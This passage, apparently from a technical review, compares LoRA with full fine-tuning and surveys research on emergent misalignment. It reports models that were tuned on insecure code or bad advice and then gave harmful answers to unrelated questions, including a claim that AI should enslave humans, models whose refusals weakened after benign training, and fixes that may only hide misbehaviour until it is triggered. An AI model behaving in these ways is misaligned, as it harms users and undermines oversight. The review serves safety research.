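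*How Much is Too Much?* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. At ranks from 8 to 128, LoRA scored about 4 to 5 points higher than full fine-tuning on general knowledge questions in both models. But those questions were the same kind as in the training data, and both methods used the same learning rate. For questions from other subjects, the paper's tables compare LoRA only with the untuned model. Neither study shows which method handles unfamiliar prompts better when each has a well-chosen learning rate.

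### Transfer, old behaviour and intruding formats

When a tuned model receives a prompt unlike its fine-tuning data, it may apply the new skill, behave as it did before tuning, or use the format of the fine-tuning answers where it doesn't fit.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that skills transferred from mathematics to programming. After they trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, its score on programming problems rose from 37.5% to 55.1%.

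Rathore and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics with LoRA, and its old behaviour on legal questions seems to have remained. Its accuracy went from 34.25% to 34.47%, or about two more correct answers out of 940. Some answers may have changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, but overall accuracy barely changed.

Early in one run by Ren and colleagues, after 20 steps of training on long mathematical reasoning, the model's average response on IFEval, the test of precise instructions, had grown from 3,700 tokens to 28,300, and its score had fallen from 64.2% to 35.6%. A narrow training format doesn't always carry over to other prompts like this. Hewitt and colleagues' models tuned on poems or short programs could still answer general requests.

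A model can score higher on a new subject just by formatting its answers better, without learning a new skill. Training Llama on medical questions raised its legal score from 34% to 58%, and Rathore and colleagues suggest that the model learned abstract, transferable skills. But they counted an answer as correct only if its text matched the reference exactly. Untuned Qwen scored 11.3% on medical questions with four options, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have answered in the wrong form. Training it on school mathematics raised this score to 26.6%, still close to chance. The same medical training lowered Llama's score on another mathematics test from 31.2% to 21.0%, so a better format evidently didn't make up for the damage there.

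### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, argue that SFT memorises its training data while reinforcement learning finds rules that carry over to new cases. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed a rule, which the prompt always stated:

- In a card game, the model combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.
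- In a navigation task, the model follows directions through a city. It chose between compass directions in training and between turns such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

The table shows success under the changed rule, counted per game for cards and per step for navigation.

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
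| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The starting model had already received some SFT and could still navigate well from text when given the unfamiliar turns. The fall to 1.3% therefore looks more like interference from a learned format than a failure to learn navigation. The rule never changed in the training examples, so the model could predict every answer without using the sentence that stated the rule. This can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning also used only one rule.

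Reinforcement learning's gains in these experiments depended partly on feedback from a checking program, which let the model revise its answers. On the card game, the gain under the changed rule was 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.48 with one. Reinforcement learning failed when Chu and colleagues started it from the base model, which didn't follow instructions well enough to earn rewards. It also couldn't restore performance under the changed rule after too much SFT.

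The choice of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples may account for part of the gap in generalisation between SFT and reinforcement learning (RL). *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering these examples to make vision-language models generalise better.

Ren and colleagues found that training data had large effects on language models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs on about 20,000 examples of each kind in the table. Qwen3-32B wrote the long reasoning, and the researchers kept only the mathematics solutions with correct final answers. Countdown is a game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

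| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions to the same problems | 74.8% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

The most surprising result is that training on Countdown, a game that involves only simple arithmetic, improved performance in mathematics more than training on short solutions to real mathematics problems did. The model probably transferred a way of working, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed attempt, rather than mathematical knowledge.

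The human-written solutions, which were often short and sometimes skipped steps, made the model worse at all three. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem within mathematics in *What Should SFT Learn?*, using data from a related collection. After one epoch of ordinary SFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 rose from 39.4% to 53.0%, but its score on the harder problems of the AIME 2024 competition fell from 8.5% to 2.3%.

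They could largely fix this without changing the examples, by giving more weight to tokens that depend on the problem. For each token, they compare the base model's probability with and without the problem in the prompt:

c = (log p_with − log p_without) / (−log p_without)

The score c helps separate arbitrary wordings from tokens worth learning, which a token's probability alone can't do. It is limited to values between 0 and 1. If seeing the problem raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, c is 0.70. If the preceding words already determine the token, c is close to 0. The final weight rises with c and with the current model's probability for the token. With these weights, the model reached 75.2% on MATH500 and 19.8% on AIME.

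The gains also depend on the base model. After training on the same long mathematical reasoning, the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 improved in programming by 17.6 points and the 8-billion-weight model by only 1.9, while the 1.7-billion-weight model gained little or got worse on every test. Size isn't the only factor, since training on Countdown raised InternLM2.5-20B's mathematics score only from 53.7% to 54.5%, perhaps because the model had learned too little mathematics beforehand to apply what it had practised.

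Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Shenfeld and colleagues used, on the same mathematics questions and for the same number of steps. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. The comparison isn't a fair one, because SFT learned from a larger model's solutions and the two methods used different amounts of compute. But together with the programming results, the higher scores are good evidence that SFT can do more than memorise.

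### Short training and low learning rates

A developer who had stopped the mathematics run early would have reached the opposite conclusion. These are averages over three runs:

| Training steps | Mathematics | Programming | Science questions | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| 80 (one epoch) | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
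| 640 (eight epochs) | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

Responses were longest when scores were lowest and became shorter as scores recovered. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model copies the length of the reasoning before it learns to reason well. Repeating examples also helped. With the same number of steps and batch size, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a programming score of 51.7%, compared with 45.4% for one pass through 20,000.

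The recovery isn't always complete. Granite-4.1-8B-Base improved from 7.8% to 43.8% in programming, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and recovered only to 42.3% by the end of training. Too much training can also lower even mathematics performance, as happened after 16 epochs at a constant, doubled learning rate.

In a single epoch of training, lowering the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00001 made transfer worse. Scores fell from 42.2% to 34.4% in programming and from 54.3% to 40.5% on precise instructions. This seems to conflict with the evidence that low learning rates reduce forgetting.

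The low-rate run may simply have been at an earlier stage of the same process. After two epochs, it closely resembled the standard run after half an epoch:

| Peak rate and steps | MATH500 | AIME | Programming | Science | General knowledge | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005, 40 steps | 88.1% | 39.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 69.5% | 45.4% |
| 0.00001, 160 steps | 88.9% | 39.0% | 38.2% | 40.1% | 69.4% | 41.6% |

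If so, the low rate kept the model longer in the stage where it had learned the format but not yet the skill, rather than causing a different kind of damage. Continuing the low-rate run for several more epochs would test this.

The studies of forgetting also used easier tasks. Most started from instruction-tuned models and trained them to give fairly short answers, which often took only a small change in the weights. Long reasoning is much further from what a base model would write, and a small change may do little more than make its answers longer. A low learning rate is a sensible default for a small adjustment to a finished model. But when a developer is teaching a base model to reason, an early drop in scores on other tests is weak evidence that the training has failed, and it makes sense to train for longer before giving up.

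Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. After training on ordinary mathematics problems with long reasoning, the three models that Ren and colleagues tested for safety complied with harmful requests much more often. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning did much less damage. Before training, 6.3% of Qwen3-14B's responses to harmful requests contained several phrases that excused the request, for instance as educational. The share rose to 31.0% after training without the reasoning and to 67.3% after training with it. Longer reasoning leaves more room for such phrases, so these counts may exaggerate the difference.

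## Narrow harmful data and broad misbehaviour

A language model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect and named it emergent misalignment. Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt later compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same insecure code and found the effect almost only with LoRA. But they found no such difference when the training data were openly harmful, and they have tested only one family of models.

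### The original finding

According to Nature Asia's press notice *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose solutions had undisclosed security flaws. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the tuned model did so over 80% of the time. The tuned model also gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated test questions, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it sometimes suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans.

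Most later studies use eight questions and the scoring method from Betley and colleagues. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so nonsense doesn't count.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to harmless questions, from the weakened refusals that even benign fine-tuning can cause. The two problems don't always occur together. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct but saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests.

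### The same insecure code with LoRA and full fine-tuning

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples. They used the same starting weights, prompt template, batch size and number of steps for both methods. As a control, they trained other copies on secure solutions to the same tasks.

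Their LoRA adapters had rank 32 and covered all the linear layers. They scaled the update by α divided by the square root of the rank, instead of by the rank itself. With α at 64, the multiplier is 11.3 instead of 2, so comparing LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00001 with full fine-tuning at 0.00002 is less uneven than it looks. The table shows the share of 800 answers that were misaligned in each of five runs with different random seeds.

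| Seed | LoRA, insecure code | LoRA, secure code | Full, insecure code | Full, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75% | 0.25% | 0.12% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 5.12% | 0.12% | 0.62% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 5.50% | 0.00% | 0.75% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 2.88% | 0.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 4 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The main comparison combines seeds 1 to 4 and gives 3.41% for LoRA and 0.34% for full fine-tuning. The base model showed the same pattern, with 1.84% and 0.06%. LoRA had no effect on the instruct model with seed 4, so a single run could easily have missed the difference.

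The two methods had also used different training software and hardware. When Drake and Eberstadt trained LoRA with the full fine-tuning script and its learning rate, 3.50% of answers were still misaligned. Full fine-tuning ended with a higher training loss (0.20 to 0.22) than LoRA did in this check (0.16 to 0.17), so it hadn't simply trained for longer or fitted the data more closely.

They also tried other learning rates for full fine-tuning on insecure code:

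| Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned answers out of 800 | Coherent answers in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.277 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.00002 (main runs) | 0.202 | 1 | 87 |
| 0.00001 | 0.178 | 7 | 429 |
| 0.000003 | 0.159 | 6 | 196 |

These results make the difference look smaller. The main learning rate was probably too high, since lower rates fitted the data better. The fully tuned models also answered most of the ordinary questions with code, which the scoring doesn't count as misaligned. At the lowest rate, 6 of the 196 coherent prose answers (about 3%) were misaligned, compared with about 6% for LoRA with seed 0. The 3% is very uncertain because it is based on so few cases, but the tenfold difference in the main result may be closer to twofold among prose answers.

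Another test favours the original interpretation. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a related model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and got it to answer mostly in prose by asking it to reason first. At most 1.8% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned. They tested only one training run, with fewer than 130 such answers in each condition.

### Rank and learning rate

At a learning rate of 0.00001, the share of misaligned answers fell as the LoRA rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. The share also fell among coherent prose answers, so the higher-rank models' tendency to answer in code more often doesn't fully explain the drop.

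Drake and Eberstadt had predicted that rank 1 would do worse than rank 64 at every learning rate, but this failed at the lowest one:

| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
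| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

At the lowest learning rate, the rank-1 adapter learned almost nothing about the task, so it had little chance to pick up bad behaviour. Among the prose answers, misbehaviour seems to rise as an adapter starts to learn the task, then fall as the adapter masters it. Drake and Eberstadt therefore treat rank and learning rate as a combined dose.

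Training loss alone can't explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The rank-1 adapter had a loss of 0.198 and gave misaligned answers in 15.8% of its coherent prose, while the fully tuned model had a similar loss of 0.202 and did so in 1 of 87 cases.

Low learning rates often reduce forgetting, but they didn't prevent this problem. At rank 64, the lowest rate produced the most misaligned answers.

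The effect of rank also depended on the model. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank. Drake and Eberstadt tested only one learning rate and one seed for each, so a different setting might have produced the effect.

### A misaligned persona direction

Their explanation is that the model already has a direction in its activations associated with general harmful behaviour, which earlier researchers called a misaligned persona. Moving along this direction also makes insecure code more likely. A small update may use it as an easy way to lower the loss, which causes general misbehaviour as well. A larger update has enough freedom to learn the coding habit separately. Unlike an intruder dimension, the persona direction exists before fine-tuning.

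They found the direction, P, by subtracting the model's average activation during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. Δ is the change that fine-tuning made to the model's average activation on a fixed set of texts. The cosine of the angle between Δ and P is positive if fine-tuning moved the model towards the persona and negative if it moved the model away. The table gives this cosine for two sets of texts, the answers used to calculate P and the original model's answers to other questions.

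| Update | Texts used to calculate P | Independent texts |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the first set, LoRA moved the instruct model towards the persona, while full fine-tuning moved it away. On the second, both moved it away, but full fine-tuning moved it further. The results therefore better support the claim that full fine-tuning leaves the model further from the persona than LoRA does than the claim that the two methods push it in opposite directions. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the model away from P by about the same amount, so that movement isn't specific to insecure code.

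For the weights, they calculated how much of each update ΔW lies along the persona direction, compared with chance:

enrichment = ‖pᵀΔW‖² / (‖ΔW‖² / d)

Here p is P scaled to length 1, ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared weight changes, and d is the width of the residual stream (5,120 in this model). A random direction would give 1 on average. LoRA gave 3.7 on insecure code and 1.7 on secure code, while full fine-tuning gave about 1.4 on both.

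The difference is clear, but 3.7 times chance is only 3.7/5,120 of the squared change, or about 0.07%, so nearly all of the LoRA update lies in other directions. P also came from models trained with LoRA, which may favour LoRA in this comparison. As a check, Drake and Eberstadt built a second persona direction by prompting the original model to behave either maliciously or ethically. They had predicted that LoRA's update would be concentrated along this direction too, but it wasn't.

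Their interventions give better evidence that such directions can cause misbehaviour. Adding P to the base model's activations raised the share of misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Adding the second persona direction to the original instruct model raised the share to 11.5%. But adding P to the instruct model at the same strength produced no misaligned answers out of 800.

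It is much less certain whether LoRA relies on the persona because it lacks the capacity to learn the coding habit. In the main runs, LoRA at rank 32 fitted the training data better than full fine-tuning did, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of capacity. The fully fine-tuned models didn't learn the habit especially well either. Over three seeds, 19.5% of their coherent code was insecure, compared with 13.7% for the secure-code control.

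Drake and Eberstadt also moved the original model's activations towards P. The loss fell at a rate of 0.52 for insecure code and 0.37 for secure code, which means much of the drop did not depend on security flaws. In checkpoints from full fine-tuning, misaligned answers never exceeded 0.75%, even at step 11 of 750, so the model doesn't seem to have adopted the persona early and then lost it.

### Openly harmful advice

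Full fine-tuning gave no such protection when the training data contained bad medical advice. These are the results for the instruct model with seed 0:

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.75% | 0.12% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.25% | 1.00% |

Full fine-tuning on the bad advice also produced about 24% misaligned answers in the 7-billion-weight model.

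This agrees with two earlier studies that Drake and Eberstadt describe. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by full fine-tuning on harmful advice in models with up to 14 billion weights. Soligo and colleagues (2026) did so in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B. They argued that a model can fit such data more easily and more stably by becoming harmful in general than by becoming harmful on one subject. Drake and Eberstadt add that this may depend on the update as well as the data.

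More openly harmful data didn't always produce more misbehaviour. Full fine-tuning on risky financial advice gave 13.9% misaligned answers and on dangerous sports advice 6.4%, averaged over the base and instruct models. Both datasets were rated more openly harmful than the medical advice, which gave 21.7%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the amount of misbehaviour depends on how close the training task is to general misbehaviour inside the model, and on the capacity of the update. Their direct measure of this closeness barely separated medical advice from code, so the suggestion remains a hypothesis.

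### How uniform is the effect?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found better evidence that closeness to the training data matters, but they reject the idea that the model takes on a general evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the model's activations. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the more distant prompts drew less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only prompted to act evil showed no such consistent pattern.

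The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that gave the best result. But they also changed the data directly, rewriting harmful advice as programming tasks and insecure code as requests for advice. The code format produced less misbehaviour, with an average drop of 52.5%. Format may therefore explain part of the difference between insecure code and medical advice in the Oxford experiments.

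They also found that harmful training data don't all strengthen the same direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Drake and Eberstadt likewise found only partial overlap between the directions from different datasets, so the two groups disagree more about whether "persona" is a good name for these directions than about the measurements.

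Domingues and colleagues tested how far the effect varies between models. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets using LoRA with the same rank, scaling and learning rate as Drake and Eberstadt. For each of eight kinds of harmful behaviour, they measured

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 10% to 28%, for example, is a shift of 0.2. The average shift was 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 in Llama-3.3-70B and only 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. Ministral lost general ability, which may have raised its score. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, LoRA left part of 48 of its 64 layers unchanged, so its result may not mean it would resist other updates.

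When trained on insecure code, these models scored an average of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. The 3.41% that Drake and Eberstadt found with nearly the same LoRA settings is therefore not typical of LoRA in general. The training still changed the models, shifting discrimination by 0.18 on average. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and didn't test full fine-tuning.

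How far misbehaviour spreads also depends on the type of request. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained LoRA adapters on harmful advice, tutoring, critiques or summaries about medicine, finance or sport. Misbehaviour spread more to the same type of request on other subjects than to other types of request on the same subject. For example, a model tuned on harmful medical tutoring is more likely to misbehave in financial tutoring than in medical summaries.

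Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misbehaviour mostly increased as training loss fell, the opposite of the trend at rank 64 in the Oxford experiments. Zhang's team mainly used harmful advice instead of insecure code, which may explain the difference. For one model and dataset, they also tried several learning-rate schedules, but none gave clearly safer answers at a similar or lower loss.

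Emergent misalignment may be easy to reverse, but the evidence depends on details of the data. Askin and colleagues found that training on good answers in almost any subject and form removed most of the misbehaviour. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice restored their model, and that later bad advice no longer affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid and lasting recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They could still produce emergent misalignment, so their results cast more doubt on claims about recovery than on the effect itself.

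### Choosing LoRA or full fine-tuning for safety

There isn't enough evidence to choose full fine-tuning as a safety measure. It may reduce the risk when the training data contain hidden flaws, but only Qwen2.5 models have shown this, and the advantage is smaller among prose answers. It offers little or no protection against openly harmful data. A developer using LoRA can't rely on a higher rank either, since 5.1% of the rank-64 adapter's answers were still misaligned at the lowest learning rate.

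Changing how the training prompts describe the task worked better. Drake and Eberstadt used a method called inoculation, which presented the insecure code as a security exercise the user had requested. Across three seeds, the LoRA models' misaligned answers fell from about 5% to none in 800. The models also learned less of the coding habit, and the insecure share of their code fell from about 27% to 10%. This weaker learning matters little if the flaws are unwanted, but inoculation requires the developer to know or suspect that they are there. Domingues and colleagues also cite evidence that some remedies only hide the problem until a particular context triggers it.

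Blocking the persona direction during training is riskier. In a LoRA run on insecure code with seed 0, it reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%. But when Drake and Eberstadt pushed the model away from the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter one. They think training offset the push by making the model rely more on the direction, which caused the extra misbehaviour once the push was removed.

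With either method, checking the training data for harmful or flawed answers is probably more useful than changing the number of trainable weights. Developers should also test the tuned model on ordinary questions outside the training subject and compare its answers with those of the model they started from. If the tuned model answers in code or another format from its training data, they need enough prose answers to tell whether it has become safer or has only stopped answering the questions.
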